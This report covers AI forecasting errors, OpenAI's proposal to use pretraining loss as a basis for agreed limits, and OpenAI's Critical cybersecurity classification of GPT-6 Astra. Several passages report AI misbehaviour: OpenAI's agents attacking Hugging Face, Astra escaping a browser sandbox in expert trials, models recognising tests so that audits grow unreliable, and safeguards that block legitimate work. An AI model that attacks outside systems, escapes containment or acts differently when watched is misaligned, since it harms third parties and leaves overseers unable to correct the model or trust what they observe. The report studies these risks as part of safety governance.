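| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on every question. The experts did better, but gave what actually happened an average probability of only 25%. The four questions are not independent tests because they concern the same technology, so a single surprise, such as reasoning training, can make all the forecasts wrong. The institute has since warned that the median expert in its newer panel also seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

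Forecasters who expect rapid change have overestimated its pace. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers in March 2027 and then speed up research. The self-assessment *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, AI systems would overtake the best programmers about a year later than predicted.

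Amodei correctly predicted that AI would write a growing share of code, but he expected it to happen too soon. In March 2025, he said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction, and Anthropic uses the technology more than most companies do.

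METR's findings may change the grade for *AI 2027* again. Mowshowitz thinks the twofold acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The comparison with the scenario is loose because its multipliers refer to algorithmic research, while METR's estimate covers the total pace of improvement, including gains from compute.

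### The range to 2030

With errors this large over one to three years, a single forecast for 2030 would be hard to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes three plausible outcomes by then: progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short; it could continue at its recent rate; or it could accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research.

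Extending the time-horizon trend gives an idea of how wide that range is. Starting from a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026, the seven-month doubling time that the report cites would give a horizon of about 1,900 hours after four years, nearly a working year. An 89-day doubling time would give 1.4 million hours, or about 700 working years. No one could time people on tasks of that length, so METR's method would stop working long before 2030.

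## Loss as a yardstick of capability and a basis for limits

Benchmarks saturate, but developers can measure pretraining loss on the same text for many generations of models. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the AI industry use loss as a shared measure of progress. He also wants developers to agree on loss values that they will not go below until they can better monitor the resulting models. As a first step, he published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5.

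### What OpenAI published

OpenAI measured these losses on its own program code. Hindustan Times describes the test text as a fixed snapshot that the models did not train on. Pachocki chose this measure because OpenAI relies on it most. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general abilities.

Loss can be converted into the average probability a model gives the correct token. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to e^−0.99, or 37%, and GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to e^−0.91, or 40%. These are geometric averages. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, but a real model gives some correct tokens a probability near 100% and others a much lower one.

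| Base model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These small differences in loss compound over a passage. With a difference of 0.15 per token, the later model gives a 100-token passage of code a probability e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as high as GPT-4 does.

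### From falling loss to agreed limits

Pachocki argues that pretraining loss tracks general capability, since he sees later training mainly as a way to draw out abilities the model already has. New abilities appear as the loss falls, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones, and developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models with a lower loss to be harder to check, because current audits of their behaviour will become less reliable and the models will more often recognise that they are being tested. He concludes that developers should agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning that a model writes out.

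The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said they want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have.

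The claim that new abilities are unforeseeable supports having a limit, but it makes choosing one harder. If nobody knows which abilities will appear between a loss of 0.76 and 0.70, nobody can show that 0.72 is safe and 0.70 is not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Any first limit would therefore be a place to stop and check, without evidence that danger begins exactly there.

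### Years of progress at nearly the same loss

The most obvious objection to treating loss as a measure of capability comes from OpenAI's own chart. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. Yet METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

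Pachocki concedes that loss misses gains made after pretraining, but he could answer that the abilities were latent in GPT-4 and that OpenAI needed years to elicit them. Loss would then measure what developers might eventually get out of a model, which nobody can measure independently. If a base model doesn't show an ability today, it may lack the ability altogether, or developers may not yet have found the training that elicits it.

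If developers had agreed in 2023 not to train models to a lower loss than GPT-4's, they could still have made much of the progress in mathematics and programming that reasoning training brought. The limit would have slowed one source of progress and might have encouraged developers to spend more on the others.

The loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and to a smaller extent to automated research, though he reports that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. If that contribution grows, a better model could help find methods that lower the next model's loss, which is one reason he wants limits soon.

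### Whether lower loss produced the new abilities

The mathematical results are the most striking evidence for Pachocki's view. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking solutions started to come after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doubts it shows that the lower loss caused the solutions, because many things improve from one model to the next. For example, the newer model may also have had better reasoning training or more time to work on each problem.

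OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving an older base model the same post-training as the new one, then letting both work on the same problems with the same amount of computation. If only the model with the lower loss solved them, that would be much better evidence than a comparison of successive products. Even then, the result might depend on some feature of the new training text that lowers the loss on code and also helps with mathematics.

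A lower loss doesn't always mean that a model is right more often, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more accurate model can have a higher perplexity if its confidence has grown faster than its accuracy. Take 100 questions with two possible answers each:

- An older model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on 70 questions and 40% on the other 30. It gets 70 right, with a loss of 0.63.
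- A newer model gives the correct answer 99% on 80 questions and 1% on the other 20. It gets 80 right, with a loss of 0.93.

A limit on loss would stop the older model before the newer one, even though the newer model answers more questions correctly. Overconfidence alone probably doesn't explain large differences in loss between well-trained models, but it could explain small differences near a limit.

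### Tokenizers, test text and a possible artefact

The loss also depends on how the tester splits and presents the text. Suppose the negative natural logarithms of a model's probabilities add up to 250 for 1,000 characters of code. If the vocabulary splits the code into 275 tokens, the loss is 250/275, or 0.91. If another vocabulary has longer tokens and splits the same code into 250 tokens, the loss is 250/250, or 1.00, although the model predicts the code equally well. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes avoids this problem. With one byte per character, both cases give 250 / (1,000 × ln 2), or 0.36 bits per byte.

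OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer uses fewer tokens for the same code, the later models would look worse than they are, and part of the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would not be real. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI has acknowledged how little held-out text it used.

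Testers often cut a long text into overlapping windows and average the loss over them. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) finds that the length of the input also biases the result. Tokens near the start of a window are harder to predict because the model is given little of the preceding text, and short windows contain a larger share of such tokens. An agreement on limits would therefore have to specify the text, the unit and the length of the windows.

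Microsoft has shown that companies can compare their models' losses. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its MAI-2 Base on the same OpenAI code and reported a loss of 0.819, or an average probability of 44% for the correct token. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman expects that other developers will need to use bits per byte and different test texts to compare their models, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's code was a special case.

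Outsiders can't repeat the measurement while the code remains private. Publishing the code would let them, but it could then leak into training data. Under a limit, developers might want a *higher* measured loss. A company could raise it by leaving out training text that resembles the test, or by choosing a test text that its model predicts badly, while keeping most of the model's other abilities. Independent testers with several secret texts could make this harder.

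### Equal losses and different training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested when models with the same loss also perform alike. They used more than 6,000 saved copies of models that differed in training text, architecture, tokenizer, size and other settings. For each copy, they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The relation between the two losses followed the formula

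task loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on the given text can reach on each kind of test, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text shifted this curve a lot, while changing the tokenizer or architecture had only a small effect. Model size, the length of the passages in training and the optimiser settings hardly mattered.

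The table gives results for two very different architectures, the transformer Llama and the state-space model Mamba, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. All six models have about 420 million parameters and had trained on about 8 billion tokens.

| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct benchmark answers |
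|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted parts) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

With the same training text, the two architectures score similarly on both measures. But the models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on general text and still do much worse on the benchmark answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. A rule barring models with a loss below 3.50 on general text would have stopped the Pile models and allowed the better FineWeb-Edu models.

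Lourie and colleagues call this relation the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and say that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if the training data stay fixed. This claim goes somewhat further than the experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who measured the loss on correct answers. Forecasts of test scores often fail because of the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. In one case, the loss on a set of science questions fell regularly even though the Mamba models never scored better than chance. Du and colleagues found that models with equal losses had similar benchmark scores, but they too kept the training text the same.

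The finding best supports using Pachocki's measure for research inside one laboratory, where a team changes the architecture but keeps the same training text. It gives less support to comparing GPT-3.5 with a model from 2026, because developers usually change the training text between generations. For the same reason, Microsoft's 0.819 does not establish that MAI-2 Base has the same abilities as the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. Bits per byte would correct for differences in the tokenizer but not in the training text.

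### How far the loss can still fall

How much improvement remains depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. Here is the part of the loss that better models could still remove, with two invented floors:

| Loss | Removable part if the floor is 0.50 | Removable part if the floor is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.76 (the model with the new mathematical results) | 0.26 | 0.11 |
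| 0.69 (middle of the next range) | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.50, but 64% if it is 0.65. If the loss above the floor shrinks with compute C in proportion to C^−0.18, as in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit for ordinary text, this step would take about 6 times the effective compute with the lower floor and about 280 times with the higher one. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, developers would reach 0.69 in about eight months in the first case and two years in the second. The exponent for OpenAI's code may well be different, so these numbers only illustrate how much the estimates depend on the floor.

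The floor also affects how far apart the limits should be. Near a floor of 0.65, a drop of 0.02 could be a large advance, while the same drop would have been minor at GPT-3.5's level. Pachocki says more generally that progress on the measure will appear to slow as models approach the floor, while smaller gains will bring larger leaps in ability. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow increasingly large jumps. Lourie's team found that fitting the floor from small models is unreliable.

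### Compute, loss and tests as triggers for safety duties

Researchers who welcomed OpenAI's disclosure often compared loss with training compute, which the European Union already uses in regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would reach that threshold with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. Training Grok 4 took roughly 50 times the threshold compute.

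Compute is convenient because developers know it before training starts and can calculate it the same way for any model. But it doesn't reflect improvements in method. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that used to need 10²⁵, while falling well below the threshold. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, considers loss a better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit.

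Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, and developers can forecast it before a run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. They could therefore prepare safeguards before the model exists, or stop pretraining when the loss reaches the limit. However, a limit on loss does not account for anything that happens after pretraining.

Tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what people want to prevent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic prefers such tests, though it has not named a specific alternative to perplexity. Testers can apply them to the finished system, with its reasoning and tools, but someone has to think of the ability and build a test for it. The model must also exist before anyone can test it, and it may behave differently if it recognises the test.

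Four invented models illustrate the gaps:

| Model | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Loss below 0.80 | Passes a test of breaking into computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model with older methods | Yes | No | No |
| The same model after much more reasoning training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Smaller model with better pretraining | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small specialised model that can design dangerous viruses | No | No | No |

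Only the test distinguishes the first model from the second. None of the three triggers catches the last, specialised model, because its training was small, its loss on code is high and nobody tested it for biology. A regulator could combine the triggers, using compute to decide which developers must report, a forecast of the loss to decide when they must have safeguards ready, and tests to decide which safeguards they need. Catching the specialised model would still require a biology test that applies regardless of the size of the training run.

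### GPT-6 Astra: acting before certainty

Tests seldom give a clear answer as soon as a model becomes dangerous, so developers also have to decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Its internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

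- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on expert judgement and tests from the previous few days. Before settling on a final classification, OpenAI tightened network access and the protection of the model's parameters, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. It also had monitoring programs check the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

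On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. The judgement took time because OpenAI needed more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. So it built another test from 20 serious flaws, disclosed between June and August, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

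Acting on a suspicion makes sense when wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly acting on it. If an unprotected Critical model would do 50 times as much harm as a month's delay, the delay is worthwhile once the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 2%. OpenAI did not publish a probability or a calculation of this kind. The wording "cannot rule out" still sets a low bar for acting, because it puts the burden of proof on those who consider the model safe.

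This classification caused only some of that summer's delays. OpenAI also paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it did not restart a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Astra was not involved in the attack.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September, which *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first release at the Critical level. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt other users' legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity.

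OpenAI still acted late on security. Its staff were already using Astra internally when the test results caused alarm, and some of that use did not meet the security standards the company then considered necessary. A forecast of Astra's loss could have led OpenAI to adopt those standards before training ended, but it could not have shown that the model would be able to break out of a browser.
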